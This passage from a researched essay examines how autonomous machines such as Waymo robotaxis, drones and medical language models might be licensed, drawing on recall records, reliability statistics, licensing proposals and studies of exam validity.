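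*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

On 19 April 2026 Waymo recorded five events in Phoenix in which its cars passed ramp closure signs and drove into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Investigators would probably suspect the cones if seven human drivers had gone through the same kind in one day, but the program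 is at least as likely to be the cause when all seven cars run the same one.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases the car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company adopted these checks out of caution when it first put its cars on the road, and that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

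At about 5 p.m. the requests began to arrive much faster than usual. A modest overload is enough to cause long delays. Suppose the assistants can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two every minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. Waymo has not disclosed its real figures, and its representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it had per car, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

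Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Not every stop happened at a dark signal, since some cars were stuck behind other traffic. SFCTA appears to have confused stops with cars when it stated that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

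*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Between 2 p.m. and midnight, the city received reports of 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

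Stopping to ask is a sensible rule for one uncertain car, and it had worked in smaller power cuts. It failed when hundreds of cars followed it at the same time and needed answers from the same group of people. Testing a single car, however thoroughly, would not have revealed this. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company manages each car separately instead of as part of a larger system.

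Human drivers also handle junctions badly when the power is out, but they don't wait for permission from a shared office. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send requests less often.

### Would different programs fail differently?

If the problem is that all the cars run one program, using several should help. Suppose five companies each supply 200 of a city's thousand cars, and each program fails independently in one situation out of 1,000. The average number of errors is still one. Failures will happen about five times as often as with a single program, but each will normally affect 200 cars instead of a thousand.

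This depends on the programs failing independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

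Six of the programs never failed, and the average version failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some students had made equivalent mistakes in the geometry. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs, so even careful separation of the teams would not have prevented every joint failure.

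Engineers often run three programs and take the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's counts are detailed enough to calculate how well this would have worked on average across all possible sets of three versions.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | 1.1 |
| Majority of three, with the failures that occurred | 37 |

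Three programs would have been about 19 times as reliable as one, a substantial gain for tripling the work. But a designer who assumed the programs failed independently would have claimed a gain of about 640 times. Having one person check another's work also improves reliability less than independence would imply, for a similar reason.

Machine learning could make this better or worse. Developers can train a second model more cheaply than they can hire a second team, but models often learn from much the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question has four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the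 same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured how often models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, and found that mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. This is a problem for designers who hope to catch errors by comparing two models, because the comparison misses an error when both give the same wrong answer. At 60 per cent agreement, it would miss three in five of the questions that both models got wrong.

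These experiments used written questions and models that are now old, so their percentages do not apply to cars. But there is some evidence of similar failures in robotaxis. In October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. Bauranov compares this with a crash eight months later, in which a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. The two companies had written their software separately, but both cars kept moving after a collision when they should have stopped. Two crashes can't establish a rate, but pulling over is an obvious rule for any programmer to write, so separate teams could easily make the same mistake with it.

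American robotaxi passengers currently have little choice of supplier. Bauranov puts Waymo's share of US robotaxi rides at more than 95 per cent. Even in a city with five suppliers, the robotaxis would share one electricity grid and might rely on the same mobile networks for remote help.

### Evidence from one copy counts for all

Lohn points out that a test of one program holds for all its copies. The same is true of experience on the road, so a fleet can gather evidence about the program that drives it faster than any human could build a driving record.

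The 3/*n* rule, which made a pilot's 1,500 hours look like weak evidence, follows from a short calculation. If failures come at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*). Someone who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

A company would therefore need three billion hours without a failure to show that a program meets the DAL A rate of one failure in a billion hours. A person who drove two hours a day would take about four million years to drive that many hours. A fleet the size of Waymo's in mid-2026, 3,871 cars, would take almost 90 years if it drove day and night.

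The rule assumes that the hours are independent trials, which is not true for shared failures. A thousand cars that drive in one city for a year provide a thousand car-years of evidence about children stepping into the road, but only one year of evidence about power cuts that darken the whole city. If no such power cut caused trouble in that year, 3/*n* shows only that the rate is probably below three a year. Adding cities improves this figure, as long as they don't all lose power or flood together, but adding cars in the same city does not. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles, so the company had a great deal of experience with junctions but very little with a blackout on that scale and a fleet that large.

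### What robotaxi crash figures can show

Deaths are the most serious outcome and the hardest to measure. Bauranov reports that Waymo had logged 200 million miles with two deaths by February 2026, or one death per 100 million miles. The US average in 2025 was 1.1 deaths over the same distance, and Bauranov calls Waymo's rate somewhat better than that of human drivers.

Two deaths in 200 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver. At the average human rate, that distance would produce 2.2 deaths. The 95 per cent range for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 0.12 to 3.6 deaths per 100 million miles, or from about a ninth of the human rate to about three times it.

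The comparison is also uneven. It favors Waymo in that the national average includes drunk drivers, old cars and fast rural roads, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities. But the way deaths are counted works against Waymo. The national figure counts a death in a two-car crash once over the combined miles of all vehicles, while a count of deaths in crashes involving Waymo attributes the whole death to Waymo, even if the other driver was at fault.

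More driving would eventually settle the question. If robotaxis were really twice as safe as the US average, the range would first exclude that average after about 1.5 billion miles and eight deaths. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and had reached 200 million by February 2026. At that pace, it would need another seven years to reach 1.5 billion, though a growing fleet would shorten the wait.

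Injuries are much more common, so differences in injury rates can be detected sooner. Waymo told CBS News that its cars had a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. Suppose people have three injury crashes per million miles on comparable roads. Over 200 million miles they would have 600, and a fleet five times as safe would have 120. The 95 per cent range for a count of 120 is about 100 to 143, or a reduction of between 76 and 83 per cent, so chance alone could not explain the difference.

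The main doubts are about the comparison, not the sample size. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study, found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The researchers all worked for Waymo, and they had to estimate the human rate because people fail to report many minor crashes that a robotaxi company must report. NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes never reach the police. Removing a correction of that size would cut a fivefold advantage to roughly three and a half times. The robotaxis would still do better, so the evidence is fairly strong that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets.

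A crash count also doesn't show how severe each crash was. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If this is correct, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with that driver, but it still counts as one injury crash. NHTSA opened an investigation that covers how the cars behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

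Injury statistics have another limit, the most important one for copies. They average over many ordinary days. The San Francisco power cut hardly affects them, because blocking an ambulance does not count as a crash. A company could have an excellent injury record and still be unprepared for the rare day when its whole fleet fails together.

### When the program changes

All of these calculations treat the fleet as one program, but many versions drove Waymo's 200 million miles. Strictly, each new version starts with no miles. The faulty release of August 2025 and the one that corrected it were 11 weeks apart, and NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week that autumn. At that rate, a version in use for 11 weeks would drive about 22 million miles. Even if nobody died in those miles, the 3/*n* rule would show only that the version's death rate was probably below 13.6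 per 100 million miles, about 12 times the US average.

Starting from zero is too harsh when most of the program is unchanged. Developers can rerun old tests, replay recorded journeys with the new software, and argue that a change to one function leaves the others alone. The school-bus fault shows how that last argument can fail, because a change in prediction made an unrelated feature dangerous. If one update in 100 introduces a serious fault that testing misses, even a predecessor's perfect record over a billion miles can't justify more than 99 per cent confidence in a new version before it has driven.

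Updates let a company correct every copy at once. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed down, and drove into it. That same day, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive if such floods were likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that the restriction covered all 3,791 cars. No authority could retrain 3,791 human drivers in a day, and many of them would forget what they had been taught.

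But a correction that reaches every car may still be incomplete, as it was with the school buses. After the roadworks incidents, Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated them all by 29 June and put them back. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo then halted freeway driving across the country. On 19 November it filed another recall for closed lanes, with the new correction still unfinished, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

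Companies can reduce the risk of a bad update by giving it to a few cars first. If the update has a fault that affects every copy and only 50 cars out of a thousand have received it, 50 cars fail instead of a thousand. But the trial has to last long enough for the fault to appear. Waymo dated its faulty release 20 August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September. The first school-bus incident that Waymo later traced to the release happened on 22 September, when most of the fleet probably already had it.

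## What would a licence for a machine consist of?

The US Air Force Research Laboratory, whose 2014 report Lohn had cited, later paid for a more detailed licensing proposal from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. In that proposal, *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) concluded that ordinary testing would generally not be enough for machines that make their own decisions. Such machines can meet too many situations to test, and one that keeps learning may later respond differently to the same input.

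Evidence-based licensure is modelled on the driving licence, which permits certain activities in certain places. A car licence, for example, doesn't allow its holder to drive a bus. A licence shows that the authority has enough assurance for the purpose, which is less than proof that the holder is safe. An authority would license a machine to carry out stated missions in stated conditions, and would widen the permission as evidence accumulated.

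Tate and colleagues give the example of a drone that plans its own route to observe a target. Strong wind pushes the drone off its route and also makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate, so it is most likely to hit a tree, building or utility pole on a windy day. The authority would license it in this order:

1. Light winds over flat ground.
2. Heavier winds over flat ground, or light winds among obstacles, as separate permissions.
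3. General operations, including heavier winds among obstacles.

The last step needs its own evidence. Suppose the drone strays at most one metre from its route in light winds and five metres in gusts, and the nearest trees are three metres from the route. It can fly safely in gusts over open ground and in light winds among the trees, but in gusts among the trees it could hit one. An authority therefore can't combine the two permissions without further evidence.

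A licence could also depend on how closely a person supervises the machine. A drone might get permission to fly under remote control first and to fly alone later. Even a licence for daytime flights in good weather could be useful, and records from those flights would count as evidence for a wider one.

But the number of permissions grows quickly, since ten conditions that can each be easy or hard make 1,024 combinations. Developers would need to reuse evidence from one combination for another, or evidence about one part of the machine for the whole. Tate and colleagues admit that even research on safety, the most advanced part of the field, offers few concrete ways to do this.

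### An answer key for behaviour

An applicant would start by writing dependability claims, such as "The system will not crash into obstacles". Smaller claims would support each large one, such as the claim that a drone can detect buildings in flight. For every claim, the applicant would supply evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence can include test results, mathematical proofs, records of earlier use and the developer's track record. This has the same structure as a safety case, but it also covers security, reliability and whether the machine accomplishes its mission.

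Testers would compare the machine's behaviour with an independent model of correct behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. It has three parts, which they compare to an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle might check that the drone's airspeed stays within 3 per cent of the target, or that the drone never comes too close to a building. Testers could use the same oracle in simulation, on a test range and in service.

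The oracle does not have to know the best action beforehand. Choosing a path across rough ground is hard, but if the vehicle gets stuck, anyone can see afterwards that the path was a bad one. Some oracles would be human experts, like airlines' check pilots.

The standard used to judge a machine has to stay separate from the machine. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the equipment the Boeing 787 uses to broadcast its position. Developers built an existing test for misaligned data packets into the software, which then handled the misalignment itself. They did not write a new test of how well the software did this, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

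Somebody has to define what counts as correct behaviour in the test. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that requirements are rarely complete or precise enough to turn into an automatic oracle, which checks the machine's behaviour against that definition. Rating outcomes is easier than specifying every action, but an oracle will still miss faults that nobody thought of when writing it.

### A licence that is partly a certificate

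Tate and colleagues want developers to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has a required property or lacks a dangerous one. Developers have to plan for these proofs when they choose the system's basic structure, because later changes can invalidate the proofs. Flight examiners make no comparable inspection of a pilot's mind. Evidence-based licensure therefore already mixes the two routes. It takes limited permissions and repeated checks from the operator route, and written requirements and design evidence from the software route.

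In a companion volume to the report by Tate and colleagues, Edmonson and Chaki argue that testing alone is inadequate because it covers only a sample of situations. Model checking instead searches every state that a model of the software can reach. A computer can search the roughly one billion possible states of software with 30 independent yes-or-no settings, but software with 300 has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Engineers have ways to shrink the problem, but Edmonson and Chaki concede that some systems remain too large. For these, they suggest a monitor that switches the system to a safer alternative when necessary, though someone must then verify the monitor.

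The checks continue after the licence is granted. If monitoring in service shows the machine's decisions drifting from the oracle's standard, the authority could recall the machine. A machine that learns would retake its tests at set intervals or after a particular event. The authority might then expand, change or reduce what the machine is permitted to do. If the authority reduced it, the owner might restore the version first approved, an option that doesn't exist for a human pilot who has picked up bad habits.

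Upgrades would require new tests too. Tate and colleagues warned of a "double effort", in which engineers make the change and then license the system again. They also concluded that the methods available in 2016 were not good enough to put learning systems into service.

### Replacing a commander's trust

The US Navy already has to decide when a pilot is ready for missions that no test can fully represent. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, examines how it does so. Naval engineers certify an aircraft by reviewing technical evidence, assuming that a qualified pilot will fly it. A pilot's commanding officer decides whether the pilot is qualified, and Costello, a naval officer himself, calls this largely a "trust process".

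To command a naval helicopter, a pilot needs at least 500 flying hours, 150 of them in rotary-wing aircraft, and must pass an oral examination that typically takes two hours. Most of the examiners are senior officers who describe difficult situations and ask what the pilot would do. One commander's favourite question is about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery. It has no right answer, and the commander asks it to find out how the pilot thinks when a checklist is no help.

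For one task, landing a helicopter at an unprepared site, Costello looked for evidence that could replace this trust. Pilots check the site's size and slope, the wind, the elevation, the escape route and the engine power available. Costello turned these checks into a "clearance envelope". The program may choose any landing spot while all the checks pass, but if one fails, it must break off and fly to a predetermined point. He used proof-checking software to look for errors in these rules. Four senior officers agreed that the rules adequately described a qualified pilot's behaviour in this task, provided the rules' assumptions held.

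He then analysed flights by a UH-1 helicopter that Aurora Flight Sciences had modified to land itself, always with a safety pilot aboard. In controlled tests it made 33 landings without a safety problem. When testers drove a golf cart into the landing zone, the helicopter abandoned its approach. In spring 2018 it made 46 more landings while supplying Marines in the Californian desert, including one in a dust cloud that hid the ground.

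The desert flights also showed the system's limits. Marines had laid out sandbags to show where to land, and the system treated the sandbags as an obstruction. It rejected sites because of small shrubs and tumbleweed, which a qualified pilot would have expected the rotor's wind to blow aside. On one flight the Marines needed water, and the safety pilot had to land manually because the system could not find an acceptable spot.

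Costello showed the results to senior officers who qualify helicopter pilots, and they unanimously decided that the system fell short. He concluded that the Navy would not clear it for this mission. Even without these problems, the 79 landings would not have settled the matter, because a person was there to intervene and, by the 3/*n* rule, that many landings without an accident show only that the accident rate is probably below one in 26.

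In their verdict, the officers partly confused safety with usefulness. Refusing to land among harmless shrubs is inconvenient but not dangerous, and the developers had deliberately given their demonstrator wide safety margins. Under Tate and colleagues' scheme, the Navy could have considered licensing the demonstrator for cleared sites only. The verdict also depends on what a few officers expect of a pilot, and other officers might expect something else.

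Costello compares the problem of measuring something so subjective with that of aircraft handling in the 1920s and 1930s, when designers doubted that they could write objective standards for how an aircraft should feel to its pilot. They eventually developed such standards, along with a scale on which test pilots rate handling. A similar scale for a program's judgement would at least show where officers disagree. Costello later reported on a summit at which government, industry and academic representatives agreed on a framework for certifying autonomous functions in aircraft. They developed it using the example of an unmanned aircraft refuelling in flight, which is again only one of a pilot's tasks.

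### What examiners take for granted

Pilot exams leave some things untested, such as what a pilot knows about tumbleweed. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) propose a method for finding such gaps. Regulators would start with the qualities a human licence tests and ask how to test a program for the same ones.

| What a human licence may test | How to test a program for it |
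|---|---|
| Physical skill, such as landing an aircraft | Simulation, with separate tests of the component skills |
| Knowledge of procedures and regulations | Scenarios in which the program has to apply the knowledge, or a proof that it always does |
| Understanding which rules matter most | A check of the priorities written into the program, or scenarios in which rules conflict |

A written exam would be a poor test because a program could memorise the answers without being able to use them. The last row covers cases such as a failing drone that must either cross a forbidden boundary into empty land or crash in a town. A drone that always obeyed the boundary would wrongly crash in the town.

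Regulators would then list what they take for granted in any adult who applies for a licence. Fisher and colleagues note that pilots know passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, may recognise a sound as bad even if they have never heard it before, and want to stay alive. Pilots would also notice if a wing came off, although no regulation tells them to keep checking for both wings. A program has none of this unless its developers build it in or the program learns it, so somebody has to test for it.

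Some requirements for human operators would not apply to a machine. A program doesn't need to be checked for aggression or an inflated ego, and one that works only at cruising altitude doesn't need a landing test. Regulators would also look at which rules the operator may sometimes have to break, and whether the controls depend on human hands, reaction times or common sense.

This is a practical way to start writing an examination, but the list of things that adults know has no obvious end. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that some of these expectations are hard to list. An examiner of people can leave the list unfinished because every candidate already knows the rest, but an authority testing a program could never be sure it hadn't missed another case like the tumbleweed. Restricting where the program works would shorten the list, which is another reason to license it for one set of conditions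 at a time.

### Learner drivers and drug trials

Many places license young drivers in stages. In a typical American scheme, a learner first drives with an adult, then alone but with limits on night driving or passengers, and finally without those limits. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2015), Sivak and Schoettle of the University of Michigan thought the reasoning behind these stages mostly did not apply to self-driving cars. A young driver who is unsafe at night may become safe with maturity and experience, but a self-driving car that can't handle night driving will stay that way until its maker improves the hardware or software. Sivak and Schoettle did see a use for stages if a manufacturer chose to restrict its cars until such an improvement was ready.

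This is a good objection to copying the rules for teenage drivers, but a weaker one to evidence-based licensure. Stages give a young driver time to gain skill, but the drone does not have to fly any better in the second stage than in the first. The authority only has to know more about it, and the first stage can provide that evidence.

In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, London and Danks (2018), philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, take their stages from medicine instead. They argue that a self-driving car would need approval both as a vehicle and as a driver. Vehicle standards assume that engineers know the conditions in which a part will work, or that a driver will judge them. For example, a driver decides whether a road is suitable for cruise control. A self-driving car has to make that decision itself, and no vehicle standard tests whether it can.

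London and Danks would approve an "ensemble", which includes the car, its software and the conditions its developers expect it to handle. A delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots is one ensemble. The same truck with the same software is a different ensemble if it delivers to every address in a city, and needs a separate approval. Each ensemble would go through three stages:

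- In early-phase testing, developers use simulations and closed tracks to find out where the vehicle fails.
- In transitional testing, they take it onto real roads under close monitoring, starting in easy conditions and adding harder ones. This stage ends only when the oversight agency agrees that the vehicle is ready to operate independently.
- In confirmatory testing, they measure its reliability in ordinary use. Trained engineers supervise it at first, and they record and investigate every intervention.

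London and Danks compare the last stage to prescribing a new drug. Only doctors can prescribe the drug, and monitoring continues for years in case side effects appear in a wider range of patients. London and Danks are unimpressed by claims such as two million miles without an accident, because the total does not show which conditions the car drove in. A developer who wanted a licence for driving in snow would have to test the car in snow.

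The comparison with drugs fails when software is updated. A drug's active ingredient stays the same throughout a trial, but London and Danks would reassess an ensemble whenever any part of it changed. Waymo replaced its faulty school-bus software after about 11 weeks, and a thorough trial could easily last longer. The agency would therefore have to approve most updates after a shorter review, and would need a reliable way to recognise the dangerous ones. Also, unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians near a test car have not agreed to take part.

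### A driving test at Michigan

Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, has developed a two-part test that is closer to an ordinary driving test. In the driver licensing test, the car must safely handle a set of prepared situations, such as another vehicle cutting in. In the driving intelligence test, it drives among simulated vehicles that behave like human traffic, and the testers estimate how often it would crash.

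Real crashes are too rare to wait for, so testers make simulated traffic behave dangerously more often than real drivers do. Suppose a car meets a dangerous cut-in once every 10,000 miles and crashes in one out of 100 of them, or once every million miles. If the simulation makes these cut-ins 1,000 times as common, the car will crash about once every 1,000 miles, and the testers divide that rate by 1,000 to recover the true one. Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that a method of this kind made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

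Liu and colleagues (2025) tried both tests on Autoware, a free self-driving program, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. Autoware passed six of the 14 prepared situations and had an estimated crash rate of one in about 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. The tests can clearly identify a poor driver, but Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi, so this result does not show whether they could distinguish a good robotaxi from one that is slightly too dangerous.

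The estimated crash rate also depends on how accurate the traffic model is. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the researchers believe, they will cause twice as many crashes as estimated. A situation missing from the model, such as a city-wide power cut, adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

Most people have taken a driving test, and Pfotenhauer and colleagues argue in *Science Robotics* (March 2026) that such familiar licensing routines may build trust in machines better than technical checklists do. American aircraft manufacturers also hoped to build public trust when they asked for federal licensing in the 1920s. But people can also trust a licence that requires little proof of competence, like Britain's driving licence before the country introduced a test. If the public trusts a machine because it has passed a driving test, the licensing authority has to make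 sure that the test deserves that trust. That depends on whether a human-style examination measures a machine's competence at all.

### Who could take the licence away?

The proposals differ in who would decide and in what would happen after a change or a failure.

| Proposal | Who decides | Limits | After a change or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tate and colleagues | The authority controlling the system | Mission, conditions and degree of human control | Recall, new tests or a return to the original version |
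| Costello | Naval certification officials | One task, within a set envelope | The aircraft breaks off when it reaches a limit |
| London and Danks | An oversight agency modelled on the drug regulator | The conditions in the approved ensemble | A new assessment |
| Liu | An independent tester, with no power to license | The situations in the test | The car can take the test again |

When the FAA revokes a pilot's certificate, an airline loses one pilot, but if an authority revoked a program's licence, every copy would have to stop, and people who relied on the service would lose it the same day. The authority might therefore hesitate to revoke the licence, even with good evidence of a fault.

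If a licence had separate permissions for separate conditions, a regulator could ban a drone from flying in heavy winds but still let it fly in light ones. This works only if someone can tell when the forbidden condition has begun. A company can keep its robotaxis off freeways because freeways are on the map, but keeping them out of construction zones is harder, as Waymo found, because the software first has to recognise the zone.

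## Does passing a human examination show that a machine is competent?

A licensing examination covers a tiny part of a job. A lawyer may practise for forty years after an examination that took a few days. Specialists in educational measurement use the term validity for how well the evidence supports what people conclude from a score. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, break the argument from a score to a licence into four claims:

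- Scoring: the examiners marked the answers properly, and the candidate did not know the questions beforehand.
- Generalisation: the candidate would have done about as well on other questions of the same kind.
- Extrapolation: a candidate who does well in the examination will do well at work.
- Use: the result is a good enough reason to grant the licence.

Extrapolation is much harder to support than scoring or generalisation. The best evidence would be that people who pass do the job well and people who fail do it badly, but people who fail a licensing examination never get to do the job. A similar comparison is possible in medicine, because American doctors can practise without specialist certificates, which many earn through a further examination. Margolis and colleagues cite studies in which certified specialists in internal medicine were a fifth as likely to face disciplinary action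 as uncertified ones, and heart-attack patients of certified doctors had 19 per cent lower mortality. However, certified doctors may differ in other ways, such as working in better hospitals. Two of the paper's three authors also work for organisations that run medical examinations. The evidence outside medicine's specialties is mixed, and scores on one simulation-based paramedic examination had little relation to errors in practice.

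Michael Kane, then research director of the National Conference of Bar Examiners, explains in *The Role of Licensure Tests*, published in The Bar Examiner, why watching candidates at work is usually an impractical alternative to examining them. People's performance varies a lot from one task to the next, even when the tasks are similar. America's medical examiners spent three years trying to develop a reliable bedside test. When two observers rated the same candidate in different situations, they agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

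Most licensing examinations therefore test a few skills that nobody can do the job safely without. Kane calls these skills necessary but not sufficient. Knowing contract law does not make someone a good negotiator, but a lawyer who doesn't know it puts clients at risk. Failing is stronger evidence of incompetence than passing is of competence, so the authority relies on years of law school and a character check for much of the other evidence that a candidate is fit to practice.

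### What a score means for a program

People who pass an examination also share common sense that the examination does not test. Fisher and colleagues wanted regulators to list this common sense. A program may have learned from text how to treat a severe asthma attack without being able to recognise one.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human tests are instruments calibrated on a particular population. A heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. They express the problem with a standard formula for the score on one question:

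*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *ξ* is the candidate's ability, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on that ability, *α* is a baseline and *ε* is chance variation. A test has "measurement invariance" if candidates of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a person and a program with equal scores may differ in ability.

The same formula can describe a whole examination. Suppose clinical ability runs from 0 to 5, and people score 50 points plus 10 for each unit of ability. A program that has read every textbook scores 88 points plus 1 for each unit. Chance can raise or lower any score by up to 3 points. A person who scores 90 then has an ability between 3.7 and 4.3, but a program that scores 90 could have any ability from 0 to 5.

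Sühr and colleagues' argument is strongest for traits that a test measures indirectly, such as personality, their main example. It is weaker for plain knowledge, because a correct dose is correct however the program arrived at it. But a licensing authority cares about how the program will handle future patients, whose illnesses won't be presented as neatly worded questions, so its method matters. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that leading reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy but frequently relied on unintended shortcuts. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models also often fail in ways that people don't. An examiner's experience of where weak candidates go wrong may therefore be little help.

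### Why a learner driver has to be 16

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, makes a similar argument about the driving test. He rejects the common suggestion that a test good enough for a 16-year-old should be good enough for a car, because passing the test is only half of the requirement and being 16 is the other half. A 12-year-old who drives superbly still can't get a licence. The minimum age stands in for maturity, which a normal driving test comes nowhere near measuring. Maturity includes noticing that something is wrong, improvising when something strange happens and allowing for other drivers' mistakes.

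Most people become more sensible as they grow up, although age is a crude measure of maturity and young drivers crash more than older ones. A program does not mature in this way, and Koopman suggests rigorous engineering as a substitute. The developer would have to show that it had built the car to a proper safety standard before the car took a driving test.

That would make the software route an entry requirement for the operator route. The requirement is sensible, since careless development is a good reason to refuse a car a test. But careful development does not guarantee good judgement, and the existing standards fit learned programs badly. Koopman's argument is more convincing as an objection to relying on a driving test than as a way to measure a machine's maturity.

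### Examination scores and patients

Language models now do extremely well on medical licensing questions. Google's Gemini answered 97.4 per cent correctly in a study summarised in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two products made for clinicians, scored 89.6 and 88.4 per cent, also far above the pass mark of roughly 60. In open-ended medical conversations, however, Gemini scored 79.3 per cent, behind GPT, which led with 88.0. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that the study is contested and that there is little independent evidence on whether such tools improve patients' health.

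In February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study of ordinary people using models that could pass the examination. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

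| Percentage of cases with a relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| By the model, while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| By the participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 |

Participants without a model did better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of those with one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, which participants did 43 per cent of the time.

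Some of the loss happened because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of what was needed. Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

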